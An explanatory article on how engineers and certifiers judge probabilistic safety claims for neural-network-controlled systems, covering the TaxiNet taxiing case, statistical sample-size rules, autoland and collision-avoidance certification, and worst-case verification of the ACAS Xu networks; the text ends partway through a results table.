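# When safety engineers and certifiers accept probabilistic claims about closed-loop systems

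## What a probabilistic reachability claim says and what acceptance means

A probabilistic reachability claim is a claim that a computer-controlled machine, such as an aircraft, car or robot arm, will stay out of a set of dangerous states with at least a given probability. Control engineers usually get this probability by running the machine many times, often in simulation, and applying statistics to the outcomes. Neural networks have made these claims more attractive, because a network that steers or interprets camera images is hard to analyse with methods built for older control software. Before such a machine can work near people, a certifier (a regulator or independent assessor whose approval the product needs) must decide whether the claim is good enough evidence.

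### An aircraft, a camera and a centreline

For several years, researchers have used a small shared test case in which a Cessna 208B in a flight simulator taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead, and software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From those 128 values, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is to the side of the centreline (p) and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction (θ). The rule φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ then sets the steering angle φ. The aircraft moves, and the cycle repeats with a new picture.

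This is a closed loop, meaning that the controller and the physical system it steers each affect the other's next step. Testing the network alone on photographs reveals little about how the loop will behave, because repeated errors in the same direction can move the aircraft to places where the pictures look different and the errors get worse. In an example from *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), the network responded to a painted runway marking as if it were the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway. With a patch over the marking, the aircraft taxied successfully.

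The reachable set is the set of all states the closed loop can enter from given starting states within a given time. For the taxiing aircraft, a state is the pair (p, θ), so the reachable set is a two-dimensional region. The runway's edges lie 10 metres either side of the centreline. If the region doesn't touch either edge, the aircraft stays on the runway during that time. Boeing set a stricter limit for TaxiNet. Its main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was that the aircraft always track the centreline to within 1.5 metres.

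### Sound bounds and sampled bounds

Nobody can check every starting position and every possible picture, so engineers approximate the reachable set. A sound bound is a computed set or number that provably covers every behaviour the model allows. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, computed one for the taxiing aircraft. To model the camera mathematically, they trained a second network on 10,000 simulator images to generate the picture for any given p and θ, with two extra inputs for variation such as the position of the centreline's dashes. They divided the plane of states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verification tool to bound the steering commands possible within it, then used those bounds to work out every cell the aircraft might enter next. Each step rounds outwards, so the resulting set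 may be too large, but it cannot miss a state that the model can reach.

For starting positions anywhere on the runway, with the nose at most 10 degrees off the runway's direction, the reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and stayed there. For some cells near the edge, with the nose pointing outwards, the analysis could not rule out a runway departure.

The guarantee covers only images that the stand-in network can generate. Five years later, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces a more faithful stand-in but still reports that no formal guarantee ties it to the real camera. Sound verification also takes a lot of computation. The paper's procedure needed 1,043 GPU-hours to settle an emergency-braking problem with only two state variables, distance and speed, and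 it spent nearly all of that time on cells that an earlier method had left undecided.

A sampled bound comes from running the closed loop from random conditions and doing statistics on the results. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) did this for the same aircraft. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline with its nose 10 degrees off, and random noise corrupted every picture. The test was whether, 100 metres further on, it would be within 1 metre of the centreline with 90% probability. Based on 381 simulator runs, which took two hours, the answer was no. The band had to widen by 0.9 or 1.25 metres, depending on the statistical method, to meet the 90% target.

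Two hours of simulation takes little compute, and the method doesn't need access to the network's internals. But random trials and worst-case analysis test different things. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares the two on a simulated lunar rover whose position estimates drift in the dark. Running 10,000 random trials from each starting state missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found. More trials would probably not have helped much, since the trial results had settled after the first 1,000. The trials likely missed these states because independent random errors almost never form the one damaging sequence that the worst-case method searches for. Whether that sequence matters in practice depends on whether real errors are independent, and errors with a common cause,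 such as glare, are not.

A single result can also combine the two kinds of bound. For the taxiing aircraft, Lin and colleagues proved safety against any perception error within limits they set from test images. The proof is sound given those limits, but the limits are statistical, since they included 99.68% of the observed errors. With limits wide enough to include 99.7%, the same controller failed the check.

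### The standard claim and the zero-failure rule

Most sampled bounds lead to a claim of the form "with confidence 1−β, a new run leaves the safe set with probability at most ε." Here ε limits the probability of a violation in the next run, and β accounts for the chance that the test campaign drew an unusually favorable sample. If engineers repeated the whole campaign many times, the bound they stated would hold in a fraction 1−β of the campaigns. The claim applies only if the new run comes from the same source as the test runs. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) ties its guarantee to the starting states and controller that produced the test data, so changing either takes the system outside the original guarantee.

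The number of test runs the claim needs is easiest to work out when every run succeeds. Suppose the true violation probability is at least ε.

1. The chance that n independent runs all stay in the safe set is at most (1−ε)ⁿ.
2. For that lucky streak to have a chance of at most β, it is enough that (1−ε)ⁿ ≤ β, or n ln(1−ε) ≤ ln β.
3. Since ln(1−ε) is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round: n ≥ ln β / ln(1−ε).

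At 95% confidence (β = 0.05), bounding the violation probability at ε = 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and ε = 0.1% takes 2,995. At about 19 seconds a run, the pace of the taxiing simulations, that is an hour and a half and sixteen hours. A bound of one in a million would take about three million runs, or some 650 days on the same machine. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than lowering ε. Going from 95% to 99.9% at ε = 1% only raises the count from 299 to 688.

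If k of the n runs fail, the condition becomes a sum over the chances of seeing k failures or fewer:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. A single failure raises the 299 runs to 473.

### Scenario optimization and conformal prediction

Scenario optimization starts from a family of candidate sets and picks the smallest one that contains all the sampled runs. On the runway, the family could be bands around the centreline, with one adjustable number, the half-width. The engineer runs the aircraft n times, records its distance from the centreline at the end of each run, and sets the half-width to the largest distance. A theorem then limits the chance that a new run falls outside the band. The limit depends on n and on how many numbers the engineer could adjust. With one adjustable number, the condition is the same as the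 zero-failure rule, which requires 66 runs for 90% statistical coverage (the probability 1−ε that a new run stays in the claimed set) at 99.9% confidence. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues used a looser formula that requires 126 runs, and this method gave their wider band, 2.25 metres either side. They got their narrower band by taking the 90% point directly from the observed frequencies, which with 381 runs could be off by ten percentage points. A single extreme run can widen the band considerably, so a variant of the method lets the engineer discard the k worst runs in exchange for a larger ε.

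Split conformal prediction adjusts an already proposed set using fresh runs. The engineer chooses a score for each run, such as the distance from the centreline, and fixes an error rate α in advance. With 99 runs and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. A new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls at or below the cut-off 90% of the time. That 90% is an average over all the batches of 99 runs the engineer might have drawn. The true statistical coverage varies from batch to batch, following a beta distribution whose standard deviation here is about three percentage points. For the claim with two numbers, the engineer uses the level that the statistical coverage exceeds with probability 1−β, which in this example is about 85% for 95% confidence.

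### A published result: three vehicles that must not collide

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies both methods to three simulated vehicles that move at constant speed and can only steer. Each vehicle has two position coordinates and a heading, so the system's state has nine dimensions, too many for conventional grid methods, which become impractical beyond about five. A trained network scores every starting state by how safely the vehicles can avoid each other, and also supplies the steering. The claimed safe set contains the starting states that score above a threshold. Because the network is an approximation, some of these states still lead to collisions.

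Lin and Bansal drew 3,684,118 starting states at random from the claimed set and simulated each one. Vehicles collided in 731 of the simulations, a raw failure rate of just under 0.02%. With β = 10%, the formula gives ε = 0.021%, which means that, at 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the claimed set is safe. The sample size is exactly what the zero-failure rule gives for ε = 0.001% and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

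These simulations contain no random disturbances, so a starting state that leads to a collision once will do so every time. The randomness behind the 0.021% comes only from how the starting state is drawn.

The method also lets its user accept a higher failure rate in return for a larger operating region, so choosing the threshold is a decision about risk. Holding β at 10⁻¹⁶, Lin and Bansal could claim 99.999% safety for a set of volume 0.56, with no failures among its samples. When they allowed some failures among the samples, they could claim 99.974% safety for a volume of 0.81. In a harder case, a rocket that has to land while avoiding no-go zones, no set reached 99.99% until they retrained the network on simulated outcomes.

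Lin and Bansal derived the bound twice, once by scenario optimization and once by split conformal prediction, and got the same inequality. They also argued that split conformal prediction is in general a form of scenario optimization, a link that O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) developed further in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, found a mistake in the conformal derivation. The engineer has to fix α before seeing the data, but Lin and Bansal set it from the number of collisions they counted. Dividing β by the number of possible counts corrects this by making the bound hold for all of them at once. With Lin and Bansal's figures, the correction lowers the bound only from 99.979% to about 99.976%.

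The holdout method also justifies the original figure, and it is simpler. The engineer fixes the set, draws fresh runs, counts the failures and applies the same binomial formula, which can use an observed count in this case. In a test on a chaotic oscillator with 1,500 samples, Dietrich and colleagues got an average ε of 2.26% from the holdout method and 2.80% from the repaired conformal method. The set must not depend on the test runs, so an engineer who tries many thresholds on those runs and keeps the one with the best-looking trade-off needs a new batch to confirm it.

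### Four grades of acceptance

"Accepted" can mean very different things in this field, and the cases in later sections fall into four grades:

- An approved product. A certifier has examined a particular machine and allowed it to operate, for a stated use and in a stated operating domain (the conditions in which it is approved to work).
- A method written into a rule or standard. A regulator or standards body has published the method as a way to show safety. Applicants may use it, though perhaps none has yet succeeded with it.
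- A joint study with a regulator. The regulator's staff have worked through the method with a company or laboratory and published what they found, without committing themselves to approve anything.
- A proposal by researchers. The method exists in papers and code.

All the work described so far consists of proposals by researchers. Boeing supplied a requirement for the taxiing network and NASA grants supported several of the papers, but neither is a certifier's judgement. Even a product's approval doesn't by itself show that the certifier accepted the probability in its file, because the reasons for approval may have had little to do with that probability.

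There are four main views on whether such a claim should count towards approval, and one person can hold more than one of them. Some engineers think the certifier can approve a system if good statistics put its failure rate below the acceptance criterion, which is the risk or failure rate that the system must not exceed. Others demand proof, and for a dangerous system they would require at least a sound bound on every case the model allows. A third group doubts that anyone can measure the failure rates that matter in software, and would rather examine how the developer specified, built and checked it. The last view is that some risk always remains, and that society can tolerate it once reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth.

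## The case for accepting probabilities: automatic landing and collision avoidance

Engineers who would approve a dangerous system on its statistics start from the fact that every approved aircraft carries some risk. Engines fail and gusts hit aircraft near the ground, so regulators limit how often the consequences may occur. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) build on this in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, arguing that safety engineering works with a tolerable hazard rate because it cannot guarantee that no harm will occur. They propose to bound how often a learned component errs, carry that bound through the hazard analysis and compare the result with the tolerable rate. In their view, this would be more ambitious than current practice for conventional car software, since the automotive standard ISO 26262 includes no explicit estimate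 of failure probability.

Airliners have carried automatic landing and collision avoidance systems for decades, and regulators approved both partly on statistics from closed-loop simulations. Anyone who rejects probabilistic claims altogether also has to account for these approvals.

### Touchdown limits for automatic landing

An automatic landing system, or autoland, follows a radio beam down to the runway and raises the nose just before touchdown. According to Airbus' *Flight Tests Videos Autoland* (2023), it has to work in visibility so poor that pilots cannot land by hand. Wind pushes the aircraft off the beam, the autopilot corrects, and each correction changes what the autopilot measures next. The touchdown point therefore varies from landing to landing, even when every component works.

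The International Federation of Airworthiness treats the arrival of these systems in the early 1960s as a turning point for certification, because they had so many interfaces and dependencies that their safety was no longer obvious. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon wrote statistics into its criteria. *AC-20-57* (1968) specified the radio beam's quality on a two-sigma basis, meaning the beam should stay within its tolerances about 95.5% of the time. It also treated service experience as essential before aircraft landed in worse weather.

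Europe's current limits are in EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules for bad-weather operations. They set an acceptable probability for each way of landing badly:

| Event at touchdown | Average | One variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Too far down the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
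| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

Most landings that exceed these limits do not end in a crash. An aircraft whose outer wheels are 21 metres from the centreline still has about a metre and a half of runway beside them. This margin helps explain why regulators can tolerate one exceedance in a million landings but demand far smaller probabilities for catastrophic equipment failures.

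The American criteria were in AC 120-28D until 20 May 2026, when the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026) incorporated a revised version of them. The limits on average probability match Europe's, at 10⁻⁶ for most events and 10⁻⁷ for a dangerous bank angle. But the FAA sets no general limits for cases where one variable is at its worst value. Its 10⁻⁵ limits apply to satellite-guided landings in which a fault gives the aircraft a wrong position. The applicant must assume that the fault has occurred, however rare it is, but may count the chance that a monitor detects it. The other variables vary as usual. The applicant must also show that, with the other variables at their nominal values, the aircraft can still land safely or go around despite the worst errors that could go undetected.

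These documents include a probability estimated by sampling in their approval criteria. The FAA's circular is guidance, so an applicant can propose another method, and EASA allows different values where an aircraft's characteristics justify them. But regulators have published the method, and manufacturers have certified aircraft with it.

### How average and limit risk combine

Each column answers a different question. For the average, the applicant draws weight, centre of gravity, wind, beam errors and the other variables from their expected distributions, simulates a landing and repeats. The criterion is

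P(exceedance) = Σ P(condition) × P(exceedance given that condition) ≤ 10⁻⁶

where the sum runs over all the conditions the aircraft may meet. For the limit, the applicant fixes one variable at its most adverse value, draws the others as before and checks that the exceedance probability is at most 10⁻⁵. Then the applicant does the same for the next variable. This is a worst-case search along one axis at a time, with random sampling along the rest.

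A requirement on the average alone would allow a high risk in rare conditions. Suppose that a particular extreme centre of gravity occurs in one landing in 10,000, and that the aircraft then misses the box 1% of the time. This contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ to the average, which just meets the average requirement, but the crew flying that aircraft would face a risk 10,000 times the average. The limit column prevents this by capping their risk at 10⁻⁵. EASA treats wind differently, scaling the average figure by the cumulative probability of the reported wind.

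The requirements protect less against two bad conditions occurring together. If two independent variables are each at their worst in 1% of landings, the limit column allows an exceedance probability of up to one in 1,000 when both are at their worst, because 1% of 10⁻³ is 10⁻⁵. The average column allows an even higher probability. The "limit" requirement is therefore much weaker than a sound bound, which would have to cover the worst combination of all the variables.

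Averages can also hide risk by mixing easy cases with hard ones. The FAA forbids applicants to multiply their probabilities by the proportion of landings that use autoland, so they can't divide the risk by a hundred because a system is used in only one landing in a hundred. EASA's averages, however, cover all the runways on which the aircraft may operate. For a particular runway with known features, EASA allows the applicant to use the limit figures as the success criteria, so the tolerated risk at a difficult airport can be ten times the average.

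### Simulators checked by flight tests

Under the zero-failure rule, showing that an exceedance probability is below 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence takes three million landings, more than anyone can fly in real aircraft. EASA notes that flight programmes typically have 100 landings. Even if none of them has an exceedance, 100 landings alone show only that the probability is below about 3%.

Engineers also use the flight tests to show that the simulator is right. They fly an instrumented aircraft, record its path, speed, control movements and touchdown point, and compare these with the simulator's output for the same conditions. The FAA reviews simulations case by case, including their aerodynamics near the ground, landing gear and wind models. Airbus completes the full assessment in the simulator once flight tests have validated it. For automatic systems, the FAA typically expects a "fast-time" simulation,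 which runs faster than real time and so makes large test campaigns practical.

Flight tests in strong winds are hard to schedule. Boeing's teams spent months preparing to test the 737 MAX 10's autoland in crosswinds, but they had reliable forecasts only a few days before each flight, according to Air Data News' *Boeing tests 737 MAX 10 autoland system in strong crosswinds*. Both regulators therefore allow some extrapolation. Applicants should aim to fly at the full wind limit used in the simulation, but if the weather prevents this, they can validate the simulator with at least four landings at 80% or more of that limit. EASA also requires that the aircraft show satisfactory margins and that the simulator match those landings.

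Airport elevation has a similar allowance. Flight tests at 5,000 feet, supplemented by simulation, can support approval up to 8,000 feet. The permitted gap shrinks as the altitude rises, and at 11,000 feet regulators give no credit for simulation. A regulator can reasonably accept a model's predictions slightly outside the tested range here because thinner air changes an aircraft's behaviour gradually and in ways that engineers understand. The same reasoning does not apply to a neural network that processes camera images, because a small change in the image can produce a large change in the output.

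The campaigns still require many runs. *Efficient estimation of probability of exceeding performance limits* puts the probability thresholds for landing between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸ and presents subset simulation as a way to reduce the number of runs. The method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Engineers might first find the worst 10% of touchdowns, then generate new landings similar to those and find the worst 10% of these, repeating the process until they reach the target probability. Six such steps reach 10⁻⁶, and at 1,000 runs per step they take about 6,000 runs instead of millions. However, later runs are generated from earlier ones, so they are not independent and the zero-failure formula doesn't apply. The search can also miss a kind of failure that gives no warning in the milder cases.

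### Collision avoidance and the risk ratio

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System on airliners, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If another aircraft gets too close, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. Almost no ordinary flights involve a near collision, so engineers measure the system's benefit by starting each simulation with two aircraft already approaching each other.

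An encounter model supplies these situations. Analysts take recorded radar tracks, pick out the occasions on which aircraft came close, and fit a statistical model to their altitudes, speeds, turns and climb rates. They can then draw as many realistic encounters as they need. They simulate each one twice, with and without the collision avoidance system, and count near mid-air collisions, usually defined as passes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is

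R = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

Suppose 100,000 encounters produce 2,000 near collisions without the system. With it, 100 of those remain, and its instructions cause 60 new ones in encounters that would have ended safely. The ratio R is 160/2,000 = 0.08. Engineers need to watch the 60 new near collisions as closely as the 100 that remain, since a system can have a low ratio and still cause near collisions. With 160 events, the sampling error in the numerator is about 8%, which is small enough for most decisions. To get a rate per flight hour, analysts multiply R by the baseline probability of a near collision in an encounter and by the number of encounters per hour, which they take from traffic data. They therefore don't have to simulate millions of uneventful hours.

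Such simulations helped engineers compare versions of TCAS II's logic and informed its standards. The simulations mattered even more for TCAS II's successor, ACAS X. TCAS II's designers wrote its rules largely by hand. For ACAS X, engineers gave a computer a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, with penalties for near collisions and needless alerts, and it calculated a table of the best advice for each situation. The table was too large for people to check line by line, so simulated encounters, with TCAS II as the comparison, became an important part of the evidence. RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, published the standard for the airliner version in 2018. By then, researchers had compressed the tables for a drone version into small neural networks, which became a popular test case for formal proof.

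The accuracy of a risk ratio depends on its assumptions about how people behave. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, an airliner's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb, and their aircraft collided with another that was also descending. A simulation in which pilots always follow TCAS would never produce that accident. Engineers can add late or contrary responses to the model, but they have to estimate how often these happen.

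The ratio also suits a system that adds protection to aircraft that pilots and controllers already keep apart. Such a system can be approved because it improves safety. A neural network that replaces the pilot's steering has no equivalent "without" case, unless the regulator chooses a human baseline. The FAA did this for autoland, requiring it to be at least as safe as a conventional manual landing with visual reference.

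### Why these numbers were credible

The disturbances were well understood. Both regulators provide statistical models of wind, turbulence and wind shear, so an applicant doesn't have to invent the distribution that its result depends on. Radar tracks serve the same purpose for collision avoidance. For a camera-based controller, the disturbance is anything that can change the image. There is no agreed distribution of worn paint, low sun and wet concrete for TaxiNet, the runway-following network. The marking that led TaxiNet off the runway would have been hard to include in a random test campaign unless someone had already thought of it.

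Validated dynamics are less of a problem for a learned controller, which can use the same tested aircraft model as a conventional one because replacing the software doesn't change the wings or landing gear. But it lacks a validated model of the camera's view, and flight-test comparisons of touchdown points provide little evidence of whether synthetic images match real ones.

Both tasks are also short. When the FAA assesses equipment failures in an autoland system, it counts exposure from 100 or 200 feet above the runway, depending on the type of system, down to touchdown. This takes roughly 10 to 20 seconds at a typical descent rate. An encounter between two aircraft is usually over in about a minute. Errors have little time to accumulate, and the simulator has few different situations to reproduce. A car in city traffic or a robot on a long shift is much harder to simulate because it runs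 for longer and meets more varied situations.

Autoland applicants also don't have to argue about the target, because they know that the figure is 10⁻⁶ and which event it refers to. Boeing set its own distance requirement for TaxiNet, but that doesn't settle what failure probability the public should accept. The missing target is the easiest gap to close, at least technically, because a regulator could choose a number.

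Finally, neither system was the only safeguard against an accident. The FAA requires applicants to show that the pilot can disconnect the autopilot and land safely or go around. Some autoland systems can also complete the landing after a single failure. Collision avoidance is a fallback for when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have not kept aircraft apart. A learned controller can have a fallback too, but a second network trained on the same images may fail in the same situations, and a human supervisor needs time to notice the problem.

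In the strongest precedent, then, regulators accept simulation only for a short task in measured conditions, with a tested physical model and protection against some of the model's errors. That description does not exclude neural networks. A network that landed an aircraft using a few conventional measurements, such as altitude and speed, could satisfy much of it. The precedent gives much less support to a network that has to interpret an open-ended scene.

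### Levy and Perl's proposal

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to apply the aviation approach to high-risk AI in general. They point out that the EU AI Act and comparable frameworks require developers to manage risk but don't set an acceptable failure probability or a way to measure it. They suggest that a public authority first set the largest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer would then use a statistical tool to check whether the system's failure probability is at most δ within that range.

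Their δ is a failure probability, the quantity written as ε in the zero-failure rule, not a confidence level. They use ε for the range of disturbances, and in their description of the tool they also use δ for a threshold on the network's scores. Separating the stages is sensible because how much risk society should accept is a political question that should be debated in public, and a developer who answers it privately while choosing a test threshold avoids that debate.

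The tool for the second stage is RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. It needs only the network's outputs and works on one input at a time:

1. Make many randomly disturbed copies of an input, for example an image with added glare.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest score that it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Use the Anderson-Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale, and test again.
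4. Calculate from the fitted normal curve the probability that a wrong answer's score exceeds the failure threshold.

A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images from a category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with an automatic emergency braking system. They take δ = 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They describe this as a structured proof of concept, and they report no measured failure rate for any braking system. The arithmetic suggests why a real result would be difficult. To bring Hoeffding's margin down to 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the number of images n has to satisfy

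n ≥ ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At 1,000 images a second, that would take about 73 million years, not counting the disturbed copies of each image. The zero-failure rule needs only 4.6 billion independent trials for the same bound. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but at this target it is so conservative that the procedure is unusable.

The measured quantity also differs from the claimed one. The target is a probability per hour, but the tool gives a probability per disturbed image, and a camera may take 100,000 images in an hour. Multiplying by the number of images doesn't give the hourly probability, because errors in neighbouring images are not independent. gRoMA also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, which leaves out pedestrians it misses without any added disturbance. Finally, the result covers only the network. One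 missed image may not affect the braking, while a full second of consecutive misses could be fatal, and only a closed-loop analysis can distinguish these cases.

Kaindl and Kramer's approach has a different obstacle. They want to use generalization bounds, which set an upper limit on a network's true error rate by adding a margin to the error measured on its training data. When they wrote, useful bounds for deep networks were only beginning to emerge, and they could still differ from the measured error by orders of magnitude.

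### Reading a rare tail from a fitted curve

RoMA's fourth step is the most doubtful. The largest of 1,000 samples from a normal distribution is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean. A tail probability of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to about 4.75 standard deviations, and 10⁻⁹ to about 6. The tool has no data that far out, so its estimate comes entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution.

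Autoland engineers sometimes do the same thing. *Flight Technical Error Evaluations for GBAS* (2018) describes fitting a normal distribution to simulated touchdown points as the usual way to model an aircraft's landing performance in certification. For systems in which a pilot steers by guidance on a head-up display, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, although these systems must meet the same 10⁻⁶ limits. A thousand landings without an exceedance only bound its probability at about 0.3%, roughly 3,000 times the limit, so showing compliance requires some kind of extrapolation.

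Suppose, for example, that touchdown errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit in 99% of landings, and that an extreme centre of gravity doubles the standard deviation in the other 1%. The overall standard deviation is about 1.015. An engineer who fits one normal curve to all the landings will calculate a one-in-a-million chance of an error above 4.82 units. The true probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, or 80 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the unusual 1%. If the target were 10⁻⁹, the same mistake would make the true probability nearly 12,000 times the target.

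An Anderson-Darling test on 1,000 landings would usually miss the problem, because only about ten of them come from the wider distribution and most of those look ordinary. Passing the test means there was no strong evidence against a normal curve in the data, which is much weaker than showing that the curve is right far beyond the data. A Box-Cox transformation doesn't help either, because engineers choose it to fit the bulk of the scores. Hoeffding's margin accounts for the choice of images but not for error in the fitted curves, so even an enormous sample wouldn't fix the bound.

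Levy and Perl recognize part of this, accepting that the formal guarantee fails when the scores aren't normal and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. When the test rejects normality, they suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores pass, or counting every case where feasible. Narrowing the range is honest if the certificate states the exclusions, but the excluded disturbances may be the ones that matter for safety.

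They also cite evidence that RoMA is accurate. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For a language model with random typing errors, it estimated a robustness of 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, even though the scores failed the normality test. These results are useful for failure rates of a few per cent, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the proposed target of 10⁻⁹, so the results provide almost no evidence of accuracy at that target.

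The limit column gives autoland some protection here. In the centre-of-gravity example, an engineer who held that variable at its worst value would see the aircraft exceed the boundary in about one in 126 simulated landings. A few thousand runs would expose the problem without any assumption about the tail of the distribution. This works because centre of gravity is already on the engineer's list of variables to check. For a network that interprets images, someone would first have to discover which feature of the scene to check.

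## The case for worst-case proof

Random tests expose a dangerous situation only if they happen to include it. Engineers who demand proof want a method that doesn't depend on luck or on someone suspecting the right feature in advance. Some researchers also demand proof for general-purpose AI, as a later section describes.

### What a failure rate leaves open

Suppose a controller is unsafe from one in 100,000 of its starting states, and engineers test it from 10,000 states drawn at random. The chance that every test misses the unsafe states is (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, so about nine in ten such test campaigns would find nothing wrong. The engineers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting an unsafe state at least once.

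After 10,000 clean tests, the zero-failure rule supports the claim that the violation probability is at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The claim is true, since the real probability is 10⁻⁵, 30 times smaller. But that probability applies to a starting state drawn at random from all the starting states. If an airline opens a daily route that enters the unsafe region, the controller will fail on that route every day.

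The claim also allows the unsafe region to have any shape. With two state variables, a square that covers 10⁻⁵ of the state space spans only about 0.3% of each variable's range. With five variables, a box that covers the same share spans 10% of each range, because 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵. Such a box could include many ordinary-looking encounters. The region could also be a thin sheet across the whole space, which few random starting points would fall in but many trajectories would cross.

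Design and training faults make this worse because they cause systematic failures, which recur whenever their trigger recurs. When a part wears out at random, a second part will probably still work, but a second copy of a faulty network fails on the same input. An attacker can also search for the trigger, in which case its rarity in random tests offers little protection.

The remaining argument is that some losses cannot be undone. A warehouse operator can correct a robot after it drops a box, but a mid-air collision kills people before anyone can learn from it. Irreversibility alone supports a smaller ε, as aviation regulators already require for catastrophic failures. It becomes an argument for proof when the required ε is too small to measure.

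### How a closed-loop proof works

The engineer first writes down the starting states, the unsafe states, a model of how the system moves, and limits on disturbances such as wind. The proof then repeats a cycle:

1. Bound the network's output. For the current set of states, a verification tool calculates limits on every command the network could give.
2. Propagate the set. The engineer uses the model to find every state that those commands could lead to under any permitted disturbance, rounding outwards.
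3. Check the new set against the unsafe states. If they don't overlap, the new set becomes the current one and the cycle repeats until the time limit. If the new set fits entirely inside an earlier one, the system stays safe indefinitely, because everything that follows has already passed the check.

The first step is difficult because of the network's nonlinear units. Most networks in this field use ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If a ReLU's input has the same sign throughout the current set, the tool can replace the unit with a linear formula. Otherwise it must examine the positive and negative cases separately or use a looser bound that covers both. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

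A failed check does not show that the system is dangerous. Suppose an aircraft is 4 to 5 metres to the right of the centreline, and each second its controller removes 10% of the offset. After one second it is between 3.6 and 4.5 metres away. A crude tool that uses only the range of offsets (4 to 5 metres) and the range of corrections (0.4 to 0.5 metres) has to allow for any combination of the two, so it gets 3.5 to 4.6 metres. The true range narrows by 10% every second, while the calculated range widens by 10%. After 32 seconds, the true positions span about 3 centimetres and the calculated range extends beyond both edges of the runway. Better tools track how the correction depends on the offset, or divide the range into small cells, but both methods take more computation.

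### Checking the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, advises turns. Its table of advice needed more than 2 GB of memory, so engineers explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no action needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

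Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that this was not enough for the networks, because their inputs vary continuously and an input that causes an error can lie between the tested ones. Their tool either finds an input that violates a stated property or proves that none exists. To avoid checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, it temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output disagree, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits the problem into the active and inactive cases only after five repairs. Once it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, it could often settle the rest without further splitting.

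They checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold (lower is better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
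| Advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | Four proved, one counterexample, one no answer |

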